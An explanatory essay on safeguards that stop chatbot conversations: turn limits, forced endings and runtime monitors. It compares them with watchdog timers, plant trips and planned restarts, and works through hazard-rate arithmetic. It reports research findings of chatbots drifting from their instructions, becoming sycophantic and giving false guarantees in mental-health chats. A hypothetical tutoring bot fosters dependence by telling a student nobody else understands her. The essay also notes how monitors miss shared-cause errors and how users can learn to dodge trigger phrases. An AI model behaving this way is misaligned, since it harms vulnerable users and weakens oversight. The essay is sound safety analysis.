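# Turn limits, forced endings and runtime monitors as safeguards for language models

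## How chatbots change over a long conversation, and the ways to stop one

Turn limits, forced endings and runtime monitors are safeguards that intervene in a conversation between a person and a chatbot. A *turn limit* ends the conversation after a fixed number of exchanges, whatever its content. A *forced ending* stops the conversation because of something in it. A *runtime monitor* is a separate process that reads the conversation as it happens and can trigger actions ranging from an on-screen warning to a call for a human reviewer. Operators (the companies that run chatbots) use these safeguards because a chatbot that behaves well for five replies may behave worse after fifty. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged this weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

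One *turn* is a user's message and the reply to it. A *session* is one continuous conversation in which the model can read the earlier messages. Most sessions are short. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.5 turns in WildChat, a widely used collection of real chatbot conversations.

In a hypothetical exception, a student opens a tutoring chatbot at eight in the evening for help with quadratic equations. At turn 26, she mentions that she can't concentrate because her parents are separating. She and the chatbot return to the equations a few times, then stop discussing them. She closes the laptop at turn 60, past midnight.

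### What the model reads on each turn

A large language model is a program that produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The same program answers turn 1 and turn 60 of a conversation, and only the text it works from changes.

OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless". The model keeps nothing between replies, so to continue a conversation, the app resends the earlier messages every time. *Context windows*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the same process. The input on each turn is the whole history plus the new message, and the reply becomes part of the next input. All the text the model reads when it writes a reply is called the *context*.

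At turn 41, a tutoring chatbot reads its own forty earlier replies along with the student's messages. It has no separate record of having written them. Developers can insert replies that the model never produced, as Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains, and the model will continue from those. If the chatbot promised something it shouldn't have in reply 30, the promise stays in the text, and every later reply has to follow on from it.

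The *system prompt*, which contains the operator's standing instructions, comes before the student's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company's apps put one at the start of every conversation. The one in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 System Prompts* (2026) is about 3,000 words long and covers topics ranging from bullet points to eating disorders. The published text is probably incomplete. When the programmer Simon Willison questioned a later version of the model, its replies described further blocks of instructions that Anthropic does not publish (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026).

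The system prompt stays the same length while everything after it grows. If the prompt has *s* words, a user's message *u* and a reply *r*, then at turn *n* the prompt's share of what the model reads is

*s* / (*s* + (*n* − 1)(*u* + *r*) + *u*).

With a 3,000-word system prompt, 50-word user messages and 250-word replies, the prompt makes up 98 percent of the text the model reads at turn 1, 52 percent at turn 10 and 14 percent at turn 60. If a tutoring company uses a 300-word prompt with messages and replies of the same length, the prompt's share falls from 86 percent at turn 1 to below 2 percent at turn 60.

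The system prompt's influence can differ from its share of the words. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In a small Llama 2 model, attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. Simple dilution would have produced a smooth decline, with no sharp drops between turns. Li and colleagues suspect that these drops help cause the model to forget its instructions, but they observed only that the two occur together.

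A model can also take in only so much text at once, a limit called the *context window*. For Anthropic's current models the limit is up to a million tokens, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse well before the window is full. When a conversation nears the limit, an app can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, a method that Anthropic's *Compaction* describes. The student's 60 turns would fill perhaps 3 percent of a million-token window, so on a current model the window does very little to limit a conversation like hers.

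### Forms of drift

*Drift* is a change in a model's behaviour during a session away from what its operator intended, though the term is also used for several quite different things. *Drift No More?* (2025) calls this change alignment drift and separates it from context drift, in which relevant information gets lost or garbled in the text the model works from. It models context drift as fluctuating within bounds, whereas much earlier work assumed that it worsened steadily.

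The clearest change in a long conversation is that a chatbot stops following its instructions. The tutoring company tells its chatbot never to give finished answers, but by turn 20 the chatbot is giving them. Li and colleagues found that chatbots drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, even when the instructions were as simple as always replying in French. The chatbots even began to follow the instructions given to the other chatbot in the conversation.

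A changed persona is harder to spot. Training gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a pattern in three models' internal activity that tracks how close the model is to it. Chats about coding and writing stayed close. Therapy-like chats moved away, as did philosophical ones about AI, which makes the student's evening a fair example of the risk. One detail matters for any safeguard that counts turns: the model's position depended mostly on the latest user message, and much less on where the model had been a turn earlier. On that reading turn 60 is risky because of what people tend to be writing by turn 60. (What they write then does, of course, depend on the fifty-nine turns before it.)

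Another change is growing agreement with the user, or *sycophancy*. Jain and colleagues distinguish flattering or overly agreeable replies from replies that adopt the user's point of view. Four of the five models they tested gave more agreeable advice when given a person's chat history or a saved profile; the fifth, GPT 5.1, showed no significant change. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when two models talk to each other, debate gives way to friendliness as the conversation goes on, so the general tendency may not require a user.

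Operators worry most about safety behaviour weakening as a conversation goes on. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, ran simulated psychiatric chats in which comforting replies gradually turned into guarantees that all would be well, or into acting as a doctor. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, also found that concerning replies increased over the turns, though less so in most newer models. They argue that replies that each look kind can together do harm by reinforcing the belief or dependence the user arrived with. In both studies, another language model played the user with instructions to push for a failure, so the results show that such failures can happen but give little evidence of how often they do.

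Lastly, errors build on earlier errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple task, which was to repeatedly look up a number and add it to a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong answers in the history. They call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation, and text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes. Qwen3 models trained to write out their reasoning first did not show the effect. For ordinary conversation, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models which take a wrong turn do not recover.

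These forms of change do not all call for the same remedy. The *hazard rate*, which is the chance that the next turn goes wrong given that none has so far, helps in choosing one. If it rises with the turn number, a turn limit removes the most dangerous part of a session. Fading instructions and self-conditioning suggest that it does rise. The persona results suggest that the topic matters more than the turn number, and some of Weilnhammer and colleagues' conversations went bad just after the first turn, long before any sensible limit would have stopped them.

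### What sets a safeguard off, and what it does

Four things can trigger a safeguard: a count of turns, a clock, a classifier or the model's own choice. The first two are the simplest and don't depend on what the conversation is about. A *classifier* is a program that sorts text into categories, such as "self-harm" or "harmless", and is the usual core of a runtime monitor. OpenAI runs classifiers over ChatGPT's replies and blocks some replies. Anthropic sends certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry from Claude Fable 5 to an older model, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*. To let the model trigger a safeguard itself, the operator gives it a command that it can write into its output, and the surrounding software carries the command out.

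A trigger may lead to a *hard interrupt*, a stop that the user cannot override within that session, or a *soft interrupt*, a reminder, warning or pause after which the user may continue. Triggers and actions can be combined in twenty possible ways, about fifteen of which have a familiar example. Some of these examples come from outside AI chat, and operators adopted some to save money.

| Trigger | Action | Everyday example |
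|---|---|---|
| Count | End the session | Bing Chat's turn limit in 2023 |
| Count | Pause it | A free plan takes no more messages until the quota renews |
| Count | Switch model | A free plan drops to a smaller model once the quota is gone |
| Clock | End the session | A shop's support chat closes after ten idle minutes |
| Clock | Pause it | A parent's bedtime lock shuts the app until morning |
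| Clock | Remind the user | ChatGPT suggests a break in a very long session |
| Clock | Alert a person | A phone sends a parent a weekly report of hours in the app |
| Classifier | End the session | An automatic moderator removes an abusive user from a group chat |
| Classifier | Pause it | ChatGPT withholds a flagged reply, and the user can write again |
| Classifier | Remind the user | A helpline banner appears after a mention of suicide |
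| Classifier | Switch model | Claude Fable 5 passes a biology request to an older model |
| Classifier | Alert a person | OpenAI's staff review a chat in which a user plans to hurt someone |
| Model's choice | End the session | Claude closes a chat with an abusive user after a warning |
| Model's choice | Remind the user | A reply suggests talking to a doctor |
| Model's choice | Alert a person | A customer-service bot hands over to a human agent |

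One kind of reminder is not in the table because it goes to the model. In long conversations, Anthropic can restate Claude's instructions in a note appended to the user's message, which puts them back near the end of the context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found that reminders of this kind slowed drift in models playing students but did not stop it.

Each trigger for ending a conversation has a weakness. A turn limit applies equally to a conversation about algebra and one with a user in despair. A classifier can distinguish the two, but it makes mistakes. OpenAI says that some content got past its blocks because the classifier underrated how serious it was. When the choice is left to the model, the model has to recognise that the conversation has gone wrong while working from the same context that led it astray.

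### Trips, resets and safe states

A *trip* is the moment a safeguard acts. Suppose the tutoring chatbot's replies are all decent until turn 52, when it tells the student that nobody else understands her the way it does.

A turn limit of 30 would have ended the session four turns after she first mentioned her parents, when nothing was wrong. This is a *false trip*. A limit of 100 would never have been reached, so it would have failed to act when something was wrong at turn 52. This is a *missed trip*. A classifier can make both errors in one session. It might trip at turn 12, when she writes that question 4 is killing her, and then pass the reply at turn 52, which seems warm when read on its own.

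Whether an alert is wrong depends on what the safeguard is meant to catch. Suppose a tutoring company's monitor alerts a school counsellor at turn 30, when the chatbot's replies are fine but the student may not be. The alert is a false alarm if the safeguard is meant to catch bad replies, but quite possibly correct if it is meant to catch people in trouble. Any published error rate therefore depends on which of these purposes the researchers had in mind.

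If a safeguard ends the session at turn 52 and the student opens a new one, that is a *reset*. The context is empty again except for the system prompt and whatever she types first. *Carry-over* is whatever survives the reset. She may paste in the last few messages to avoid explaining everything again. The app may also have saved notes about her. Claude's memory across chats is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), although it leaves out topics such as health unless the user opts in. Saved notes can matter because, in three of the models that Jain and colleagues tested, a saved profile increased flattery more than the raw chat history did. The student also still has the idea that nobody else understands her, which a reset doesn't change.

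When the safeguard acts, it puts the system into a *safe state*, a condition its designers choose because it does little harm. For a chatbot, she might see a locked text box, a helpline number, a plainer model or a handover to a human. If she had been stuck on question 4, a locked box would have delayed her by a couple of minutes. If it locked at midnight, when she was halfway through telling someone about her parents for the first time, that might be the worst moment of her evening. The same action can therefore protect one user and hurt another, so for each safeguard we need to find out whether it reduces harm, for whom, and with what drawbacks.

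## Watchdogs, trips and planned restarts in engineering

Three methods that engineers use to stop or restart machines automatically resemble the safeguards for chatbots, and engineers have used them long enough to learn how each one fails. A *watchdog timer* restarts a computer that has stopped responding. A *protective trip* shuts down a plant or reactor when a measurement passes a limit. A *planned restart* returns a program to a fresh state on a schedule, even if nothing has gone wrong.

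### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a counter, often on a separate circuit, that runs down to zero. The software it monitors has to restart the counter at regular intervals, which programmers call kicking the dog. For example, a program that controls a motor might restart the counter once per cycle, every 5 milliseconds, when the counter takes 20 milliseconds to run out. As long as the program is working normally, the counter never gets much further than a quarter of the way down. If the program gets stuck and stops restarting the counter, the counter reaches zero and the circuit resets the processor, without anyone having to notice the fault or work out its cause.

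However, crashed software often keeps running from some random place in its code and may go on kicking the watchdog by accident, as Ganssle (2011) points out in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*. A *windowed* watchdog makes this less likely because it resets the processor if a kick comes too early or too late. For the motor program, the window might run from 4 to 6 milliseconds after the last kick, so a crashed program kicking every few microseconds would trip it at once. In a program with several tasks, every task except the one that kicks the watchdog can also fail. Ganssle therefore recommends kicking the watchdog only after the program has done several unrelated things correctly.

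Even a good watchdog can miss a program that runs on time but gives wrong answers. Ganssle retells the story of a kitchen extractor fan whose lights flashed and whose three speed buttons all produced high speed, until its owner switched it off and on at the breaker panel. The fan's controller was still running and responding to its buttons, so a simple watchdog might well have missed the fault.

A drifting chatbot is like the fan. When the tutoring chatbot tells the student at turn 52 that nobody else understands her, the reply still arrives on time and in fluent English. The closest thing to a watchdog in a chat app is the timeout that shows an error message when no reply arrives, so it wouldn't catch this. A turn limit would eventually stop the session, but it isn't a watchdog, because it trips however well the software is behaving and no healthy signal resets its count.

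Watchdogs do show chatbot designers why a safeguard should be independent of the system it monitors. In May 1994, the computer on Clementine, a spacecraft that had just spent two months mapping the moon, apparently hung and left one or more thrusters firing. The designers had written a timeout to shut the thrusters off if this happened, but the timeout was part of the software that hung. The processor also had a watchdog circuit, which the team had left unused over the objections of its lead software designer. Controllers on Earth sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. By the time a hardware reset worked, the fuel was almost gone, and the team had to abandon a planned visit to an asteroid. An operator who relies on a chatbot to end its own conversations has a safeguard with the same weakness as Clementine's timeout, because it depends on the system that may fail.

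### The Mars Pathfinder resets

Resets turned out better for Mars Pathfinder, which landed in July 1997. A few days into the mission, its computer began restarting itself. Glenn Reeves, who led the spacecraft's software team, explained why in an email that circulated widely among programmers.

*What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) reports that the computer repeated a fixed cycle every eighth of a second. One task distributed data from the instruments, and another scheduled the next round of data collection. Each checked that the other had finished. On Mars, the distribution task sometimes missed its deadline because it needed a *lock*, a marker that lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. The low-priority weather task was holding the lock. It would normally have released the lock quickly, but several medium-priority tasks kept taking the processor first. The urgent distribution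 task was therefore waiting for a less important one, a fault called *priority inversion*. When the scheduling task found the distribution task unfinished, it reset the computer.

Ganssle uses the term "watchdog" for a mechanism that restarts a system if its work isn't finished by a deadline. Reeves describes one piece of software checking another in this way, which is less independent than using a separate circuit.

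The resets did less harm than people first thought. Jones (1997), in *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, reported that each one lost data. Reeves corrected this, explaining that a reset delayed the rest of the day's commands until the next day, but the spacecraft kept the data it had already collected. His team had designed the spacecraft to recover from resets and had tested it through several in a row for the descent through the Martian atmosphere. That was one reason they had given the fault low priority when they saw it before landing and couldn't reproduce it.

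A reset cleared the blockage but did not fix its cause. To find it, the engineers ran the same activities on Earth with a recording tool deliberately left in the flight software. They reproduced the fault in under 18 hours, then sent up a patch that let the weather task temporarily take on the priority of the task waiting for it.

A reset can hide the fault it relieves if nothing records it. Ganssle describes a product, with several thousand units in use, that had become slow to respond. Its software was crashing up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog was restarting it each time with no visible sign. The tutoring company could be in a similar position if its students opened a new chat whenever the old one turned strange. It would see many short sessions and might mistake them for success.

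### Protective trips

A protective trip acts on a measurement. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes how process plants build trips under two international standards, IEC 61508, which applies across industries, and IEC 61511, which is for process plants. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in a tank. If the pressure passes one threshold, an alarm sounds. If it passes a higher one, a controller cuts the signal that holds a valve open. The valve then closes and stops the flow, which puts the plant in its safe state.

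Power holds such a valve open and a spring closes it, so a power cut also stops the flow. Engineers call this design *fail-safe*. The trip also needs a sensor, controller and valve separate from the plant's normal controls, because a fault in those controls may have caused the pressure to rise. Lundteigen notes that in real plants two safety systems sometimes share a valve as a compromise.

After a trip, the plant should normally stay stopped until an operator resets it by hand, a practice called *latching*, as the consultancy Kenexis explains in a podcast on IEC 61511. For reactors, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* requires that a protective action started by hand run to completion. Ganssle witnessed a failure in a system without a latch. A gauge that measured the thickness of hot steel with gamma rays crashed, and its watchdog closed a lead shutter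 over the radioactive source. The company's vice-president of engineering put his head in the path of the beam, and the crashed program, still running, then reopened the shutter. But Kenexis also mentions an ice storm in Ohio that froze every manual reset in place, and says that automatic reset is sometimes the lesser hazard.

A runtime monitor is the chatbot's version of a trip. It acts when a classifier's score crosses a threshold that the operator sets. The comparison is weakest at the sensor, because a classifier estimates danger from wording. Engineers can calculate the pressure at which a tank will burst and measure that pressure directly, but nobody can calculate the score at which a warm reply becomes harmful. Users can also learn which phrases bring up the helpline banner and avoid them.

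Latching doesn't carry over well to chat apps either. In a plant, an operator can find out why the trip happened before restarting. A hard interrupt in a chat app usually locks only the session. The student may be the person the trip was meant to protect, yet she can reset it herself in seconds by opening a new session, without anyone checking what went wrong.

IEC 61508 provides a useful benchmark because it grades a safety function by how often it may fail when needed. For functions needed no more than once a year, the lowest grade allows a failure rate between 1 and 10 percent, and the highest allows less than 1 in 10,000. A monitor that missed one dangerous conversation in five wouldn't meet the requirement for even the lowest grade, and a popular chatbot would need its monitor many times a day, far more often than these limits assume.

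### Voting among sensors

A sensor can miss a real danger or report one that isn't there, so plants often install several and combine their signals by voting. In one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can trip the plant, while two-out-of-three voting trips it only when at least two of the three sensors detect danger.

Suppose that in a given month each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real rise in pressure and a 1 in 100 chance of reporting a false one, and that the sensors fail independently. The chances for the whole group are then as follows.

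| Arrangement | Missed trip, when pressure rises | False trip, in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in 100 |
| Two out of two | About 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two out of three | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |

If either of two sensors can trigger a trip, the system misses very little but has nearly twice as many false trips as with one sensor. Requiring both to agree makes false trips rare but nearly doubles the misses. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to agree reduces both errors, which is why plants pay for it. Lundteigen and Rausand give the general rule in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. If *k* of *n* sensors must agree, the group can tolerate *n* − *k* sensors that fail to respond and *k* − 1 that give false signals.

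According to the study guide *RPS/SSPS*, a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey trips when two of four detectors show neutron flux, a measure of the reactor's power, above 109 percent of its rated level. Operators can also trip it with either of two manual switches. The designers evidently trusted a deliberate human action more than a single detector.

These calculations assume that the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. In February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant failed to trip automatically twice, three days apart. The detection system sent its signal, but neither of the two breakers that should have cut the power opened, and the operators tripped the reactor by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the failure of both breakers to wear in the same kind of part, caused by improper maintenance.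 Voting gives little protection against a shared cause like this. In Lundteigen and Rausand's formula for two-out-of-three voting, nearly all the remaining false trips come from shared causes.

Shared causes of failure are likely to be a serious problem for chatbot monitors. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will tend to misclassify the same sentences. If the tutoring company builds its monitor from the same model as its chatbot, the monitor may rate a flattering reply as harmless for much the same reasons the chatbot produced it. Three copies of that monitor would give the same rating and add almost no protection beyond the first. Lundteigen recommends using sensors with different technologies where possible. For a chatbot, that might mean combining a classifier with a count of hours spent in the app and a button for users to report problems.

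### False trips and the dangers of restarting

Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish two kinds of false alarm from a fire detector. It may mistake the sun's reflection for a flame, or it may correctly detect a flame from a welder at work. If a classifier flags a student's complaint that question 4 is killing her, it makes the first kind of error, which a more accurate classifier would avoid. If she asks for help with an essay about suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*, the alarm is of the second kind, because the classifier is right about the subject even though nobody is in danger. To avoid a false trip there, the monitor needs to take account of what she is doing, which it can't learn just by reading individual sentences more accurately.

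IEC 61508 classes false trips as safe failures because they normally leave the plant in its safe state. IEC 61511 requires designers to estimate how often false trips will happen and take that into account. Lundteigen and Rausand show that the word "safe" can mislead, because a false trip interrupts production, stresses equipment as it stops and restarts, and leads to a start-up, when accidents are more likely. Operators who see too many false alarms also lose confidence in the system. A false trip can even cause an accident directly, as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving.

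Similar problems could plausibly occur in a chat. A student who sees a helpline banner while working on algebra may ignore it later when she needs it. After a forced ending, she has to start again with a chatbot that no longer has the earlier conversation, and she may leave out the most important detail.

### Planned restarts

Some programs deteriorate simply because they have been running for a long time. They may fail to release memory they no longer need, or accumulate small rounding errors. *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net* (Garg, Telek and colleagues, 1995) describes this as ageing, in which a server that handles requests from many clients gradually gets worse and eventually fails.

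The remedy is to restart the program before it fails. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) defines this as ending a program gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. A server can restart when few people are using it, and a long calculation can restart from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its progress. Huang and colleagues applied the method at the telephone company AT&T, including in a system that collected billing data.

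A program is unavailable while it restarts. Huang and colleagues derived the conditions under which a restart is worth the downtime, and Dohi's *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* extends their model to find the schedule with the lowest expected cost. Planned restarts make sense when the hazard rate rises with running time. If a program is just as likely to crash in its first hour as in its hundredth, restarting it every hour adds downtime without preventing any crashes.

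A turn limit is a planned restart that clears the context on a schedule, without having to detect a fault. Like other planned restarts, it helps only if the hazard rate rises the longer the system runs. The evidence that a chatbot's hazard rate rises with the turn number is mixed.

Turn limits are also timed worse than planned restarts. A server can restart at four in the morning, but a turn limit counts messages, so it always takes effect while someone is using the chatbot. An app could instead wait for a pause, such as when the student finishes a set of problems or goes to dinner.

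Restarting the billing system could clear leaked memory without losing anything useful. Restarting a chat removes the history that leads the model astray, but it also removes the work, including the equation the student was solving and the step that confused her. A summary could serve as a checkpoint, but one written at turn 52 may preserve the drift, and one written at turn 25 would omit her parents' separation.

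### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a clock error that grew the longer the system ran. The report makes a strong case for planned restarts and shows how an organisation can miss the need for one.

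After the Patriot's radar detected a missile, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then searched only that area, called the *range gate*. The system's clock counted time in tenths of a second, and the computer converted this count to seconds before making its prediction. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short, losing about 95 billionths of a second on each tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre.

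| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the target would fall outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Its designers had expected a mobile system that would run for only a few hours at each site, mainly against aircraft, but the army had kept it running in a fixed position.

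Two weeks earlier, on 11 February, the army had received data from Israel showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of running. Officials confirmed the problem and released a software fix on 16 February. They didn't use the data to calculate when the system would stop working, because they assumed that other crews weren't running it for so long. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long that was. The fix reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

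Until it arrived, the crews could have avoided the problem by rebooting every few hours. A reboot reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Rebooting every eight hours would have put a battery out of action for about 0.3 percent of the time. An instruction to reboot every eight hours would have given the crews a rule they could follow.

The army also had little data of its own. Portable recorders were available, but US commanders did not use them because they feared the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use recorders, which is how the army learned of the error.

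A planned restart would have helped at Dhahran, because the error grew steadily and returned to zero with each reboot. A simple watchdog wouldn't have, since the computer was completing its work on time. Drift in chatbots is much less predictable, and nobody can produce a table like GAO's that lists a model's error at turns 10, 50 and 100 for every user and subject. But if an operator warns people about "very long" conversations without giving a number, they have to guess what counts as very long, as the Patriot crews did.

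### When stopping is dangerous

Fail-safe design assumes that the system can stop without doing much harm. Shutting down is usually the right response for an oil platform, but an aircraft with a failed engine has to keep flying until it reaches an airport. Engineers call a system *fail-operational* if it can keep working, perhaps at reduced capacity, after part of it fails.

Lundteigen gives several examples in which staying safe means continuing to operate. Some chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could cause it to run out of control. A ship may need to reach port on reduced engine power. A nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water flowing after the reactor trips. Ganssle gives the example of a pacemaker, in which backup hardware may have to supply a few heartbeats if the computer takes too long to restart.

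A chatbot can stop safely in most conversations, but silence may not be safe for a person in distress, like the student once she starts talking about her parents. When no single state is safe in every situation, Lundteigen advises choosing the one that protects people in the most critical situation. For a chatbot, that would mean designing the stop for a user in crisis, even though most people who encounter it will be doing something ordinary. A turn limit that ends with a helpline number and an offer to talk to a human would mildly annoy someone doing algebra. A blank locked screen would be simpler for the algebra student but much worse for someone in despair.

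Continuing can also be unsafe. An aircraft can keep flying after one engine fails because its other engine still works. But if the chatbot's replies are causing the harm, continuing with the same model and the same context means relying on the part that has failed. The app needs a backup that can take over. It could switch to a different model, but that model would have to read enough of the conversation to be useful, and what it read might lead it to give harmful replies too. The app could show a fixed message written by a clinician, but that couldn't respond to what the student has just said. A human could respond if the tutoring company has someone on duty at midnight.

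## The arithmetic of turn limits and false trips

A turn limit can prevent harm only if a fresh session is safer than a long one, and most of a monitor's trips will be correct only if it makes very few mistakes or harmful chats are fairly common. The calculations below show how much each condition matters. Numbers without a named source are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real chatbot.

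### When a turn limit can help

Let *h*(*k*) be the hazard rate at turn *k*. A session survives *m* turns without a failure only if it survives each one, so the chance of this is

*S*(*m*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*m*)).

Suppose the student will send *N* messages this evening whatever the app does, and a turn limit splits them into sessions of *m* turns. If every reset takes the hazard back to its value at turn 1, she has *N*/*m* identical sessions. The chance of at least one failure is

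1 − *S*(*m*)^(*N*/*m*).

If the hazard is constant, *S*(*m*) is (1 − *h*)^*m*, and raising that to the power *N*/*m* gives (1 − *h*)^*N*. This result doesn't depend on the session length, so the limit interrupts her without changing anything else.

If the hazard rises steadily, with *h*(*k*) = 0.0002*k*, it is 0.02 percent at turn 1 and 1.2 percent at turn 60. The chance of a failure over 60 unbroken turns is then about 31 percent. Splitting those turns into six sessions of 10 keeps the hazard at or below 0.2 percent and reduces the chance of a failure to about 6 percent.

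A turn limit does harm if the early turns are the riskiest, perhaps because the chatbot tends to misjudge a student before it has learned what she needs. If the same 60 hazards come in reverse order, an unbroken session still fails 31 percent of the time. Splitting it into six sessions of 10 turns raises the chance of a failure to 49 percent, because the student goes through the ten riskiest turns six times.

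| Session length | Rising hazard | Constant hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 turns (no limit) | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 30 turns | 17% | 31% | 42% |
| 20 turns | 12% | 31% | 46% |
| 10 turns | 6% | 31% | 49% |

All this assumes she opens a new session and carries on. If she goes to bed when she reaches the limit at turn 30, her risk under the constant hazard drops from 31 to 17 percent, only because she has had half as many turns.

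### Age replacement

Reliability engineers worked out the same problem for machine parts decades ago. Under *age replacement*, a maintenance crew replaces a part when it fails or when it reaches a fixed age, whichever comes first. Izadi and Fathimanesh (2018), in *Testing Exponentiality Against a Trend Change in Mean Time to Failure*, give the formula that Barlow and Proschan published in 1965. If the crew replaces the part at every age *t*, the chance of no failure in service up to time *x* is *S*(*t*)^*n* × *S*(*x* − *nt*), where *n* is the number of planned replacements so far. With turns in place of hours, this is the turn-limit formula plus a factor for an unfinished last session. (With a limit of 25, the student's 60 turns would make two full sessions and one of ten turns.)

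Replacing a part can help only if a new part is more likely than a used one to last through the next stretch of work. Engineers call parts that meet this condition "new better than used". *Classes of distributions applicable in replacement with renewal theory implications* (Marshall and Proschan, 1972) is an early treatment of which kinds of wear make replacement worthwhile.

Many parts follow a "bathtub curve", failing often when new, less often after that, and often again when old. Izadi and Fathimanesh explain that as the replacement age for these parts goes up, the average time to a failure first lengthens and then shortens, so the best age is somewhere in the middle. A chatbot could well behave like this. If the first turn of every session in the rising-hazard example carries an extra 1 percent risk, for the misunderstandings that come with a cold start, a limit of 10 turns gives a 12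 percent chance of failure over the evening. Limits of 5 and 20 both give about 14.5 percent, and resetting after every turn gives 46 percent, which is worse than having no limit.

Interruptions also inconvenience the user. In the rising-hazard example, the 10-turn limit interrupts the student five times and lowers her risk by 24 percentage points, or about 20 interruptions for each bad evening prevented. A real chatbot presumably fails far less often than 31 percent of the time. With hazards a tenth as large, preventing one bad evening takes about 170 interruptions.

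Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, in *On optimality criteria for age replacement*, give the standard way to balance the two costs. If a planned replacement costs *c*₁ and a failure costs *c*₂, the average cost per unit of time is

[*c*₁*S*(*T*) + *c*₂(1 − *S*(*T*))] / (average time until the part is replaced or fails),

and the best replacement age *T* is the one that makes this smallest. Applied to the rising hazard, it gives a limit of 34 turns if a failure is 10 times as bad as an interruption, 10 turns if it is 100 times as bad, and 3 turns if it is 1,000 times as bad. So two operators with the same chatbot and the same data could reasonably choose very different limits. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen also show that a rising hazard isn't always enough. If it levels off too low for the costs involved, the cheapest policy is to wait for the part to fail.

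### Why averages mislead

The sessions still fine at turn 59 are not a fair sample of those that began. This is a problem for an operator who tries to estimate *h*(*k*) from its logs by counting how many of the sessions still fine at turn *k* − 1 went wrong at turn *k*.

Suppose half of all sessions are about algebra, with a constant hazard of 0.1 percent per turn, and half are about something painful, with a constant hazard of 5 percent. At turn 1 the average hazard is 2.6 percent. By turn 60 most of the painful sessions have already failed, nearly all the remaining sessions are about algebra, and the average is down to 0.3 percent. The average hazard in the logs falls steeply although no session became safer. If the operator put these averages into the turn-limit formula, it would conclude that a 10-turn limit raises the failure rate over 60 turns from 51 to 75 percent. The limit would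 actually make no difference, because the hazard within each session is constant.

This problem has already come up in research on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute the task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had proposed this hypothesis, dropped it in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him by fitting a more flexible curve and finding a falling hazard for every model.

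Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that plotting success against length across different tasks can't show how the hazard changes within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same falling curve even when the hazard within each task is constant or rising. Running the same task several times helps to separate differences between tasks from changes within them, because it shows how much of the failure is due to the task.

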